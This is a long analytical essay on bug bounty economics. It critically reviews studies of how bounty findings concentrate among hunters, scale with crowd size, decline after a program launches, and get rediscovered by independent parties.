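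Alexopoulos and colleagues measured the time between the first and latest reports of the ten most prolific reporters in each project. The median was more than eight years for Mozilla but only three for Linux, and they put the typical stay outside Mozilla at two to five years. Mozilla's top reporters had their best year about three years after they started, which suggests that they were learning. They were still reporting four years after that. In the other projects, the top reporters typically made their last report a year after their best year.

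This evidence favors lasting differences between people, but it is biased because the leaders were chosen by their total reports, and people who stay longer have more time to accumulate them. Employment may also explain part of Mozilla's result. About a third of its flaws came from people affiliated with Mozilla, compared with less than a tenth in the other projects, and someone whose job includes finding flaws will tend to keep reporting them. A fairer test would rank people by their findings in one year and then count their findings in the next. Separating skill from effort would also require a record of hours worked.

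Because stays outside Mozilla are short, a program that gets most of its reports from a few people may be getting them from different people five years later. It will then need new top reporters, who may include some of today's occasional ones.

### Would somebody else have found the same bugs?

In the 82 programs, people outside the top fifth earned 36% of the bounties. Hata and colleagues take this to mean that attracting new contributors is important. But the reports from outside the top fifth matter to security only if the flaws would otherwise have been found later or not at all. If the top fifth would have reported the same flaws a week later, the organization learned of them only a week sooner. The same doubt applies to the 64% that the top fifth earned. Ellis and colleagues consider a small number of hunters indispensable, but somebody else might have found many of the bugs those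 hunters reported.

The earlier example of five experts and 100 all-round novices shows how far credit can differ from contribution. If chance decides who reports each bug first, the novices get credit for about 40 of the 85 bugs they find together, and the experts for 45. But the experts alone would have found 60 and the novices alone 63, so 25 bugs would have been missed without the novices and 22 without the experts. By this measure, both groups contributed much less than a list of rewards suggests, and the novices contributed slightly more than the experts despite getting less credit.

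Concentration can't show whether a larger crowd is worth having. Ruohonen and Allodi infer from the uneven counts on Open Bug Bounty that more hunters would be unlikely to find many more flaws. That would be true if every recruit resembled the median hunter, who found ten flaws. But a few very prolific hunters raised the average to 226, and a platform that recruits a hundred more hunters might gain another like them.

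## Does a program with twice as many hunters get twice as many bugs?

Across 35 public programs on HackerOne, the larger crowds did slightly better than that. Maillart and colleagues counted the hunters and the rewarded bugs in each program and fitted this relationship:

Bugs ∝ hunters<sup>1.10</sup>

An exponent of 1 would mean that bugs rise in proportion to hunters, and an exponent below 1 would mean diminishing returns. At 1.10, a program with twice as many hunters has 2.14 times as many bugs, and one with ten times as many hunters has 12.6 times as many. The average hunter therefore finds about 7% more bugs than the average hunter in a program with half as many hunters.

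They plotted the logarithm of bugs against the logarithm of hunters and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the exponent. The line fits closely, with hunters accounting for more than 98% of the variation in bugs. They give the uncertainty as 0.03, which must be about one standard error, given how well the line fits 35 points. The 95% range for the exponent is then about 1.04 to 1.16, which means 2.06 to 2.23 times as many bugs each time the number of hunters doubles. Taken at face value, this range makes it unlikely that bugs grow in exact proportion to hunters.

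### What one hunter can expect from one program

Bugs rise with the number of hunters, but most hunters find only a few in any one program. The counts per hunter follow the power law described earlier, with a tail exponent of 1.63, up to a maximum that the 2017 preprint gives as about 40 bounties in its text and about 400 in a figure caption. Forty is more plausible, because the six most productive hunters in the HackerOne data from Ellis and colleagues averaged 27 bounties across all their programs.

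Maillart and colleagues also modeled why a hunter carries on or leaves. They numbered her finds in order, with k = 1 for her first bug, and defined the expected payoff as the cumulative reward up to the k-th find multiplied by the frequency of k-th finds.

| Whose finds | Cumulative reward | Frequency of k-th finds | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hunter in one program | k<sup>1.40</sup> | k<sup>−1.85</sup> | k<sup>−0.45</sup> |
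| One hunter across all programs | k<sup>1.24</sup> | k<sup>−1.05</sup> | k<sup>0.19</sup> |

A hunter who makes ten finds in one program earns about 25 times the reward for a first find, so later bugs pay better on average. But tenth finds are 71 times rarer than first finds, so the expected payoff (cumulative reward multiplied by the chance of earning it) falls to about 35% of its starting value. Across all programs, tenth finds are only 11 times rarer and the cumulative reward is 17 times as high, so the expected payoff rises by 55%. On this model, a hunter does better by spreading her work over many programs than by concentrating on one.

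To keep a hunter's payoff level within its own program, an organization would have to pay 71 times as much for her first ten bugs as for her first one. Total payments already rise faster than the number of bugs, k. They grow as k<sup>1.27</sup>, so a program that goes from 100 bugs to 200 pays about 2.4 times as much. Maillart and colleagues also multiply this by the frequency of kth bugs, get k<sup>1.40</sup>, and doubt that programs can sustain it. The extra step is hard to justify, because an organization has to pay for every bug it rewards, however rare such bugs are. The frequency also rises slightly with k, which is odd because no program can receive a tenth bug without a ninth. They grouped the data into bins that widen as k grows, which may be the cause.

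The payoff model leaves out the cost of searching because reliable data weren't available. It also can't show that any particular hunter slows down. Few hunters make a tenth find, but those who do may still be finding bugs as fast as ever. Under the power law, hunters with more than ten finds in a program end up with 26 on average, or about 17 if nobody can exceed 40. A hunter who has just passed ten can therefore expect at least seven more, while one who has just made her first find can expect only one or two more.

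Maillart and colleagues may still be right that a hunter runs out of bugs she has the skills to find. But testing this would require data on how long she spent finding each bug, which totals don't include.

### Growth between programs, diminishing returns within one

If a program's software stays the same, the formula for a crowd's findings implies that each additional similar hunter adds fewer distinct bugs than the one before. An exponent above 1 is compatible with this because it comes from comparing different programs, and a program with twice as many hunters may also have twice as much software.

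In the earlier example, 100 all-round novices, each with a 1% chance of finding any given bug, together find 63 of a small shop's 100 bugs. If the shop doubled its crowd to 200, it would find 87 bugs, a gain of only 37%. Now suppose a big shop has 200 bugs and 200 novices, but each novice has only a 0.5% chance of finding any given bug because her hours have to cover twice as much software. Together they find 127 bugs, about twice as many as the small shop's 100 novices, so a comparison of the two shops would wrongly suggest that doubling a shop's crowd doubles the number of bugs it finds.

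If the big shop's code were slightly buggier, with 214 bugs instead of 200 in the same amount of software, its novices would find about 2.14 times as many bugs as the small shop's, which matches the published result. An exponent of 1.10 between programs is therefore compatible with steep diminishing returns within every program, so an organization can't use the comparison of 35 programs to decide whether to invite another hundred hunters to its own.

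### Do hunters bring bugs, or do bugs bring hunters?

Maillart and colleagues conclude that the number of hunters who join determines a program's success. But hunters choose where to search, and they have good reason to pick programs where they expect to find bugs. In a separate monthly regression, the researchers found that organizations with more popular websites received more reports, as did programs with higher average bounties. Popularity and higher bounties could each attract hunters and increase the number of bugs they report.

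A program's age can have a similar effect, because a program that has been open for three years has had longer to accumulate both hunters and bugs than one that opened last month. The number of hunters is the fitted line's only explanatory variable, so the line can't separate the effect of extra hunters from those of age, pay, popularity or the amount of software.

Maillart and colleagues describe hunters as "enrolled" in a program, but their data come from HackerOne's public record, which seems to list only people who received a bounty. If every listed hunter were credited with exactly one bug, the exponent would be 1 and the fit would be perfect, however many other people had searched and found nothing. A close fit with an exponent near 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

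The first-reporter rule makes large crowds look even better, because hunters who find only duplicates don't appear on a list of paid hunters, and a larger crowd has more of them. In the small shop, if chance decides who reports each bug first, about 47 of the 100 novices get credit for at least one bug. With 200 novices, about 70 do. Doubling the number of people searching therefore lengthens the list by only 50%, and the exponent calculated from the list would be 0.77 instead of the true 0.45.

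Unequal productivity could also push the exponent above 1, even if no hunter benefits from the presence of others. This is an inference from the published figures, not a result that Maillart and colleagues report. A few very prolific hunters raise the average number of finds per hunter, and a program with a thousand hunters probably has several of them, while a program with ten probably has none. The typical small program therefore falls further below that average than the typical large one.

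*Artificial Increasing Returns to Scale and the Problem of Sampling from Lognormals* (2018) derives a similar effect for cities. When productivity is unequal enough, total output can appear to grow faster than population even if living in a larger city makes nobody more productive. The effect disappears in large enough samples, but a small increase in inequality greatly increases the sample size needed.

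For bounties, the effect is probably modest. If hunters in every program follow the power law described earlier, the long-run average is 2.59 finds each, but a typical program with ten hunters averages about 2.1, one with 100 about 2.4, and one with 1,000 about 2.5. A line fitted to the logarithms would have a slope of roughly 1.01 to 1.05, depending on program sizes, and capping finds at 40 per hunter would bring it closer to 1. So heavy tails could explain part of the gap between 1 and 1.10, but probably not all.

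Maillart and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for the gap either. They compare bounty hunting to open-source development, where one contribution can set off a burst of others, and propose that each new hunter starts a cascade of discoveries. But each cascade consists of one hunter's own finds. If cascades have the same average size in every program, twice as many hunters will find only twice as many bugs on average.

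Open-source developers can build on each other's published work, but hunters rarely can. Even in open source, researchers disagree about whether larger teams produce more per person. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) defend the finding that output can grow faster than team size. The opposing view is based on the Ringelmann effect, the tendency of people to contribute less each as a group grows. Maillart and Sornette argue that their critics, Scholtes and colleagues, overstated how much the two sets of results conflict. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another analysis in which output grew faster than team size, but the effect was weaker in teams of more than ten.

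### Are hunters complements or substitutes?

Two things are complements if having one makes the other more useful, as with a printer and ink, and substitutes if it makes the other less useful. Maillart and colleagues say their results show that hunters are complements. That would be true only if a hunter found more new bugs because others were also searching.

An exponent above 1 would support this if it described what happens when a single program gains hunters and nothing else changes, but the comparison between programs can't establish that. Independent hunters are substitutes, though often poor ones. They could become complements if they learned from each other. For instance, HackerOne publishes some reports, and a hunter who reads about a new technique might use it to find a flaw she would otherwise have missed. The scaling result doesn't show how often this happens.

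The researchers use this question to criticize Uber's bounty program, which launched in 2016 and was designed partly to identify and hire the best hunters. They connect this strategy to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that an organization that keeps buying from the same supplier, or from similar ones, can avoid repeated transaction costs by bringing the work in-house. In their view, Uber was treating hunters as substitutes. They warn that hunters who don't expect a job offer may lose interest, leaving the program with a smaller crowd that renews itself less often.

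That is a reasonable worry, but they offer no measurements of what happened at Uber. A company can also hire one hunter without believing that she can replace all the others. Uber could employ someone who knows its payment system well and keep paying outside hunters for bugs she misses. Trail of Bits favors the opposite policy, hiring the few most productive hunters as consultants, but neither side has shown which bugs would have gone unfound under the policy it rejects.

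Maillart and colleagues also advise programs to put resources into recruiting people who have never taken part, rather than into greater efforts to keep successful hunters, because they expect newcomers to bring different skills. The advice makes most sense for a program whose current hunters have similar skills.

Their evidence doesn't support it as a general rule. By their figures, a hunter who has found more than ten bugs can expect to find more in future than someone who has just found her first. The list of paid hunters also exaggerates what a recruit will contribute, because it leaves out recruits who earn nothing. In the small shop, listed novices average 1.35 credited bugs, but all novices who searched average only 0.63.

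A fair comparison would measure how many additional distinct bugs, weighted by severity, an organization gets per dollar spent on recruitment and on retention. Some spending may help with both. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that higher rewards at Google drew more attention from veteran hunters and also attracted new top researchers.

### Why many authors are not many reviewers

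Research on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, appears to show that having more people work on software makes it less secure. Meneely and Williams (2009) compared known vulnerabilities in the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel with its version control logs, which record who changed each file. Files were more likely to have a vulnerability if many developers had changed them, or if otherwise independent groups of developers had worked on them. In case studies of three open-source projects, they found the same pattern for files with six or more developers.

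Meneely and Williams present this as a test of Linus's Law against the idea of "too many cooks in the kitchen". But any developer who changes a file can introduce a flaw. If one developer assumes that a function has already checked the length of a message, and another removes the check, they can create a vulnerability that neither would have created alone. A bounty hunter can't introduce flaws this way, because she reports them without changing the organization's code.

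The logs also don't record who read a file without changing it, so a file with twelve authors might have had fewer careful reviewers than a file with one. Atwood argues on Coding Horror that people find it easier to write their own code than to review someone else's, so a project can easily have more authors than careful readers. *Is open source security a myth* quotes a similar objection from a critic named Levy, who accepts that the source code is available but asks, "is anyone reading it?"

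Even as evidence about authors, the kernel result has more than one explanation. Developers may have to change large, complicated files more often than simple ones, and complicated code would probably have more flaws even if one person wrote all of it. The count of known vulnerabilities also includes only those that somebody found. Maillart and colleagues treat a high count of discovered bugs as a success for the people searching, while Meneely and Williams treat it as a sign of less secure code. A kernel file with many authors could have more known vulnerabilities because more people understood it well enough to notice them, as Raymond would expect. Ruling that out would require an estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered in each file.

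## Do findings dry up after launch because hunters move to newer programs?

Reports to a bug bounty program usually come fastest right after it opens. According to HackerOne's *5 Hacker-Powered Trends You Need to Know About*, 77% of programs receive their first report of a flaw within 24 hours, and the US Army received one after five minutes. Walshe and Simpson found that the delivery company Postmates had spent $26,124 on 75 flaws within a week of launching its program.

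Maillart and colleagues measured how this front-loading fades in the 35 HackerOne programs that gave them the scaling exponent of 1.10. They counted each program's discoveries week by week, adjusted the counts to a common scale and took the median for every week since launch. The medians fell roughly as

Weekly discoveries ∝ t<sup>−0.40</sup>

where t is the number of weeks since launch. Week 10 therefore brings about 40% as many discoveries as week 1, and week 52 about 21%. The exponent has a standard error of 0.04, which puts the figure for week 52 between about 15% and 28%. Only programs at least a year old contribute to that end of the curve, so it describes HackerOne's early customers better than its later ones.

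On this curve, findings decline but continue, with 55% as many discoveries in the second year as in the first. The first ten weeks of Maillart and colleagues' curve supply only a third of the first year's total, although they write that the initial peak accounts for the majority of discoveries. Some programs don't follow the curve. Twitter's discovery rate stayed almost constant, and VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch. The researchers mention marketing, media exposure and program changes as possible reasons, but they had no specific information about either company.

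Walshe and Simpson described the discovery rate as relatively constant after the initial release in the six programs they studied. This conflicts with the curve less than it seems to, because the curve falls by only 15% between the end of the second year and the end of the third. On the cumulative charts they used, that decline would look almost like a steady rate.

### Fewer hours or fewer flaws per hour

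The number of flaws hunters find in a week is the hours they search multiplied by the flaws they find per hour. Suppose the web shop receives 40 valid reports in its first week, from 400 hours of searching, and 16 in its tenth. The shop can't tell from the report count alone whether hunters are searching less or finding flaws more slowly. If they still search for 400 hours, each flaw now takes 25 hours to find instead of ten, and the shop has become harder to break into. If each flaw still takes ten hours, hunters are searching for only 160 hours, and the remaining flaws are as easy for an attacker to find as they were at launch.

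Flaws probably get harder to find over time. Sridhar and Ng point out that a scanner can detect some flaws with almost no effort, while others take hours of mapping an organization's network and working out who has access to what. They also cite a HackerOne finding that payments rise as a program ages. This would be consistent with hunters finding the easy flaws first, although organizations may also raise payments to keep hunters interested.

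New code counteracts the decline in findings, so Maillart and colleagues advise organizations to treat a major update like a second launch by pointing hunters to the changed code or temporarily raising rewards.

The shape of the curve suggests that something replenishes the supply. In Brady and colleagues' theory, the number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. A crowd that ran the same number of tests every week would then find about a tenth as many bugs in week 10 as in week 1, and about 2% as many in week 52. The observed decline is much slower. Fading interest can't explain the difference, because it would not slow the decline. New code or new hunters with untried methods could. Maillart and colleagues suggest other explanations: people put off tasks according to priority, which spreads their work over time, and hunters attract other hunters.

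Attention and difficulty also affect each other. A hunter who has found the easy flaws in one program has a reason to move to a new one.

### Does a decline mean better security?

In *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015) tested whether the number of reports to individual programs rose or fell over time. They compared HackerOne with Wooyun, a Chinese platform where hunters could report flaws in almost any organization's website, even without an invitation. The test covered programs that had run for at least four months and received at least 50 reports, according to a US Federal Trade Commission conference transcript (FTC, 2016). Reports fell over time for most of the HackerOne programs, while the trend on Wooyun was mostly upward.

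They used the Laplace trend test, which compares the average date of a program's reports with the midpoint of the period. If reports arrive at a steady rate, the two dates should be close, and an earlier average indicates a decline. Fifty reports that followed the t<sup>−0.40</sup> curve for a year would have an average date of 4.5 months after launch instead of six. That gap is about three standard errors, enough for the test to detect.

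But the test can't distinguish a continuing decline from a burst followed by a steady rate. If a program received 20 reports on its first day and another 30 spread evenly over the year, the average report date would be 3.6 months and the test would classify the program as declining. Grossklags told the conference that some of the launch spike may be flaws hunters had stockpiled before the program opened. The US Army's five-minute report may well have come from such a stockpile. Stockpiled reports make the later weeks look poor by comparison even if hunters' effort and success stay constant after launch.

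Grossklags argued that the HackerOne companies receiving fewer reports, despite the money on offer, indicates better security. Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses* draws the same conclusion. Grossklags attributed the rise in reports on Wooyun to organizations being poorly prepared to deal with them.

Both interpretations require hunters to have kept searching about as hard as before, which can't be established from a count of reports. According to Walshe and Simpson, Wooyun was gaining almost 200 hunters a month, compared with about 75 on HackerOne. Organizations on Wooyun also had no launch day on which hunters could submit stockpiled bugs. Reports there could therefore have risen without any change in security. Zhao and Grossklags later co-wrote with Maillart the paper that attributes the decline partly to hunters leaving.

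### The evidence for migration

To test whether hunters leave for newer programs, Maillart and colleagues ran a regression on the number of reports each program received each month. In the simplest model, each additional program launched on HackerOne in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program that month, after controlling for the existing program's age, average bounty and website popularity.

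A loss of 1.2 reports per existing program is plausible. Across 34 programs, that would total about 41 reports, and Walshe and Simpson found that a new program can receive as many as 20 valid reports a day.

The researchers also expected launches to reduce findings at existing programs more when the new programs paid well. The estimates point that way, but they reach even the 10% significance level only in the model with program fixed effects, which in effect compares each program with itself over time.

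Their third prediction, that older programs would lose more, turned out to be wrong. In the two models that let the effect of a launch vary with an existing program's age, T months, the change in its monthly reports is

Without fixed effects (model 3): −2.310 + 0.106T

With fixed effects (model 4): −1.236 + 0.0755T

The loss reaches zero at a program age of about 22 months in model 3 and 16 months in model 4. For older programs, the formulas predict extra reports after a launch, probably only because they fit a straight line to an effect that levels off.

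Maillart and colleagues suggest that the result reflects their use of absolute numbers. An old program that receives three reports a month can lose at most three, even if every hunter leaves. Specialization could also explain the result. They note elsewhere in the paper that a hunter whose skills fit one program has fewer options to switch. Most of the hunters who remain in an old program may be specialists like this.

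The regression's sample is unclear. Thirty-five programs followed from December 2013 to February 2016 can give at most 945 monthly observations, but the published table lists 1,212. HackerOne had 45 other public programs at the time, but these did not disclose detailed rewards, and the regression needs each program's average bounty.

The 1,212 observations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because every existing program faces the same number of launches in a given month. In effect, the regression compares a few dozen months. Anything else that happened in a month with many launches, such as a holiday or a hacking competition, could affect all the programs at once. The published standard errors don't appear to account for this, so they probably make the result look more certain than it is.

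### Sridhar and Ng's reply

Sridhar and Ng object that Maillart and colleagues may have cause and effect reversed, since companies might join HackerOne because its existing programs are receiving many reports. The objection is fair, but this effect alone would make the estimated loss too small. If busy months attract launches, launches will coincide with high numbers of reports, which hides some of the loss they cause. The estimate could be too large only if companies joined after a busy period, just as reports were falling back to normal.

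Sridhar and Ng had better data, with over 3,800 monthly observations of private and public programs from August 2014 to January 2020. All the programs had started as private, offered cash and paid HackerOne to manage them. Together they had received more than 50,000 valid reports. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in showing that new customers don't take hunters away from existing ones.

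To deal with reverse causality, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects the number of launches but has no other connection to the number of reports. They chose the number of data breaches publicly reported in the US over the previous nine months, reasoning that news of breaches persuades executives to start a program. The regression then uses only the variation in launches that breaches predict.

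| Model | Change in an existing program's monthly reports per extra launch | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and colleagues, simplest model | −1.235 | 0.305 |
| Sridhar and Ng, ordinary regression | −0.038 | 0.01 |
| Sridhar and Ng, with instruments | −0.067 | 0.08 |
| Sridhar and Ng, with instruments and fixed effects | −0.148 | 0.16 |

Like Maillart and colleagues, they find in an ordinary regression that new program launches are associated with a statistically significant drop in reports. With instrumental variables, the estimated drop is larger, as we would expect if reverse causality had been hiding part of it. The larger estimate is not statistically significant, but only because the uncertainty grows even more than the estimate does.

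The case for preferring the instrumented estimates is not strong. Sridhar and Ng cite a Wald test as evidence that their instruments are relevant, but the statistic in their tables appears to measure how well the whole model explains reports. It jumps from 97 to 2,573 when they add program fixed effects, as a measure of overall fit would. They don't report the usual check, which is how well breaches predict launches. Their test for bias in the ordinary regression reached only the 8% significance level, and if that regression is unbiased, its significant negative estimate stands.

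Breaches may also affect reports directly. A run of breaches in the news could lead hunters to search more, or existing customers to fix their code or open more systems to hunters. Sridhar and Ng considered only one such route, flaws in software that several companies share, and judged it unimportant. If breaches make hunters search harder, the instrumented estimate understates how much launches reduce reports to existing programs.

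The estimates per launch are much smaller than the 1.2 from Maillart and colleagues, but HackerOne had many more launches by the end of the period. Walshe and Simpson counted 50 new public programs in 2018–19. About 21% of HackerOne's programs were public, so there may have been roughly 20 launches a month in total. At that rate, the estimate with instruments but no fixed effects comes to 1.3 fewer monthly reports per program, with a 95% range from 4.5 fewer to 1.8 more. The median program received four. The study therefore didn't detect an effect, but there could still be a large one.

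Sridhar and Ng are also right that private programs may have a more stable group of hunters. Maillart and colleagues studied only public programs, and new launches could draw hunters away from those while having little effect on private ones.

Sridhar and Ng have firmer evidence that reports fall as a program ages. With fixed effects, each additional month of age is associated with 0.128 fewer valid reports a month, or about 1.5 fewer a month after a year. A program at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th. Without fixed effects, the estimate is close to zero, perhaps because the companies that joined early differed from those that joined later. Sridhar and Ng suspect that the true effect of age is larger, because they couldn't account for programs that had added systems for hunters to search.

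But part of this age effect may come from hunters moving to newer programs. When a regression compares a program with itself over time, the program's age and the calendar date increase together. If HackerOne's growth gradually spread hunters over more programs, the resulting drop in reports would be counted as an effect of age. The launch estimate captures only how reports change in the month of a launch, so it would miss a hunter who tried a new program in March and left her old one in June.

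### What hunters say about choosing and leaving

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed hunters twice and interviewed 24 for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*. In the first survey, 56 hunters listed what influences them, and in the second, 159 hunters rated the resulting 54 factors.

Twelve of the interviewees preferred newer programs and six preferred older ones. Eleven used a program's age as a rough guide to how much attention it had already received, and generally expected younger programs to have more bugs left. Some who preferred older programs said these had more experience handling reports, and three interviewees mentioned that older programs regularly release new code.

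Age mattered little in the ratings, however. The researchers converted the ratings into worth scores, π, such that the chance of a hunter preferring factor j to factor k is

π<sub>j</sub> / (π<sub>j</sub> + π<sub>k</sub>)

Scope scored highest among the reasons for choosing a program, at 0.156. Age scored 0.023 and came 13th out of 15. These scores imply that a hunter would rate scope above age about 87% of the time. The age score may understate the appeal of new programs, because hunters who use age to judge saturation might choose saturation (0.047) as their reason instead.

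The survey first asked separately why hunters stop working on a program, but the researchers merged those answers with the general challenges of bug hunting, so there is no separate ranking of reasons for leaving. Slow or missing responses from program managers ranked first in the merged list, at 0.130. Secure systems, where bugs are too difficult to find, scored 0.064. Boredom, which the survey defined to include the launch of a more interesting program, scored 0.050.

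So hunters see scarce bugs and more attractive alternatives as problems of similar size, and poor communication as a bigger problem than either. An organization that answers reports slowly could lose hunters even if nobody launched a competing program. But Akgul and colleagues recruited mostly active hunters, and people who had quit might have given different reasons.

### A record that could settle the dispute

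Monthly totals can't show whether a missing report went to another program. Researchers would need a dated record of every hunter's submissions to every program, including duplicates and invalid reports, along with launch dates, invitations and changes to the code. The program records used in this dispute end in January 2020, so researchers would also need newer ones to show how hunters move today.

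Private programs offer a way to test whether hunters migrate. When one opens, a researcher could follow two groups of hunters who had been equally active in an older program, one invited to the new program and one not. If hunters migrate, the invited group should submit less to the older program, while the other group continues as before. Platforms tend to invite their most successful hunters, so the comparison would be most convincing if HackerOne chose whom to invite at random from equally qualified hunters.

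If the older program is running out of easy flaws, both groups should need more hours to find each new flaw, and more of their reports should be duplicates. If new code keeps adding easy flaws, new findings should cluster in recently changed parts of the software.

Measuring hours is the hardest part because submission records leave out searches that found nothing. Some programs already require hunters to use test accounts or connect through a VPN, and programs could use either to record those searches. Two of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed had privacy concerns about such requirements, and one disliked letting a program monitor all his traffic.

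## Do newcomers find different bugs or the same ones again?

When hunters leave an older program, the organization can recruit newcomers, but it gains little if the newcomers only find the same bugs again. To test whether they do, a researcher would compare valid reports from newcomers and established hunters on the same system at the same time, checking whether the flaws differ in type, severity or the part of the system affected.

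Both conditions matter. If newcomers test the web shop's phone app while veterans test its website, the two groups will report different flaws even if they think alike. If the newcomers arrive a year later, the shop will have fixed the flaws the veterans found and added new code, so the newcomers can't report the same flaws again, even if they use similar methods.

A count of newcomers' rewarded reports can't replace this comparison because it leaves out their duplicates, which makes newcomers' findings look more original than they are.

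### Occasional hunters on Wooyun

In *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure program*, Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014) examined 16,446 reports that 3,254 hunters submitted to the Chinese platform Wooyun over three and a half years. They concluded that more participation brings more diversity, which makes the crowd more productive.

*Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (Peters, 2015) describes a study that split bug hunters into two groups, each of which made about half of the reports. The head group had 191 people, who averaged 43 reports each, and the tail had 3,063, who averaged about three. The study covered variety in the type of flaw, its severity and the popularity of the website.

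Most of the head group specialized in cross-site scripting and SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a website's database. The flaws they found were slightly more severe on average. Hunters in the tail found more of the less common types, such as ways around access controls, ways to run commands on a server, and errors in a site's logic. The web shop's invoice flaw and the order for minus one pair of shoes would both belong to these less common types. As more hunters became active on Wooyun, reports of severe flaws came to outnumber reports of minor ones, and reports on low-traffic websites came to outnumber those on the most popular sites.

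This is good evidence that occasional hunters, as a group, report a different mix of flaws from frequent hunters. The two groups made about the same number of reports, so the occasional hunters didn't find more uncommon flaws just by reporting more. But there were 16 times as many of them. If logic errors made up 5% of the frequent hunters' reports and 15% of the occasional hunters', the average frequent hunter would still have found about two, and the average occasional hunter 0.4.

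The study provides less evidence about newcomers because it grouped hunters by how many flaws they reported, not by when they joined. The tail therefore includes someone who joined in 2010 and reported one flaw, and the head group includes the first report from a hunter who went on to report many.

The reports also don't show that different hunters find different bugs on the same target. They covered 4,269 websites, according to Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015), so the average site received fewer than four reports. Hunters chose their own targets, and different sites have different flaws. A hunter with few reports who found a logic error on a small shop's site may have been the only person to look there, and a prolific hunter might have found the same error in an hour.

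Wooyun's growing crowd clearly brought a wider spread of targets. Grossklags told Peters that this helps even large companies, because attackers can reuse passwords stolen from obscure websites. But a company that invites more hunters to its one website can't expect the same benefit. Zhao said a preliminary analysis of HackerOne's public data showed very similar patterns. If those patterns also came from totals across many programs, they would leave the same question open.

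### Specialists in the same software

In open-source projects, researchers who report flaws in the same target can be compared. Many of the prolific reporters that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied concentrated on one category of flaw, and the mix they reported was unusual for their project.

These specialists also chose different categories. At Mozilla, 13 of the 21 focused on memory errors. For Linux, ten of the 13 focused on security measures, such as permissions and cryptography. The researchers suspect that the memory specialists run fuzzers, while the others look for flaws that don't cause crashes, so fuzzers usually miss them.

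Different people find different kinds of bugs in the same software, although timing could explain part of this result. The records span about two decades, and someone who reported bugs for three years might have found a different mix from the overall one only because the project had different flaws in those years.

These specialists are also the established reporters. About half of the people who reported flaws in Mozilla or Linux in a given year were first-time reporters, but the researchers didn't compare the types of flaw they found with those found by returning reporters.

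### How often two people find the same flaw

The overlap between newcomers' and established hunters' reports provides a second test. If newcomers only repeat what established hunters find, most of their reports should match flaws that the established hunters also report. Organizations spend time handling duplicate reports, but can also use them to measure this overlap.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured independent rediscovery in four pieces of software. Their rediscovery rate is the share of flaws that at least two different parties reported, in practice before a fix became public. They counted only high- or critical-severity flaws, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity ones.

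| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The rediscovery rate is the share of known flaws that more than one person reports, which can differ widely from the share of reports that are duplicates. If the web shop has ten known flaws, and ten people report one of them while the other nine get one report each, the rediscovery rate is 10%, but nine of the 19 reports (47%) are duplicates.

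Missing records probably make these rates too low. OpenSSL's list credits only Neel Mehta with Heartbleed, so a count based on it misses the best-known double discovery. Hunters also have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, and companies may not log an outside report of a flaw their own staff had already found.

Other errors push the rates up, such as hunters submitting the same flaw under several names. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported that the first version of the paper gave rates of 15–20%. The researchers later found that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from one person reporting a bug twice, or from Google's automatic fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz, doing the same. They removed those but kept bugs reported by both ClusterFuzz and an outsider.

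Severe flaws seem to have fewer duplicates. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for flaws in the most severe of its five tiers, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two. Severe flaws may be harder to find. Organizations may also fix them sooner, which leaves less time for a second person to report them.

A low rediscovery rate doesn't prove that hunters think differently. The all-round novices from the earlier example are identical, but if only 20 of them searched the shop, they would find about 18 different bugs, and only about 9% of those would have a duplicate, which is close to the rate for Chrome.

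To judge whether newcomers find different bugs, we need to know whether their finds match a veteran's less often than other veterans' finds do. Herr and colleagues counted matches between any two parties, including a company's own staff, so we can't make this comparison from their rates.

### Why RAND's rate is lower

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, reported a much lower rediscovery rate the same year. It examined 207 zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that a private research group had collected over 14 years. After a year, outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile. CyberScoop reports 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. The three-month rates in *Taking Stock* were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, about 11 and 23 times RAND's 90-day figure.

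The main reason is probably that the two studies started from different flaws. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the software's maker. Easily found flaws are more likely to enter such a sample and to be found again. The flaws in RAND's study came from a skilled group that wanted them for attacks, and such a group has good reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find. The software also differed. About 60% of the flaws in RAND's study were in closed-source systems, mostly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues studied only open-source software.

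RAND could also miss rediscoveries that are kept secret, because Ablon's slides on the study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, define a collision as a flaw that somebody else both discovers and discloses. BASIC, a security think tank, argued that the 5.7% appears too low because it overlooks important third parties working on the same platforms. However, the *Taking Stock* rates also leave out secret rediscoveries, so secrecy alone can't explain the gap. RAND's short-term figure is also uncertain, since 0.87% of 207 flaws is fewer than two.

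Hunters who report to companies may also search where others have recently found bugs. Herr and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine, where anyone who saw the run of published flaws could have inferred that there were probably more to find. Two people who search there because of the same news aren't fully independent. This could help explain why more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

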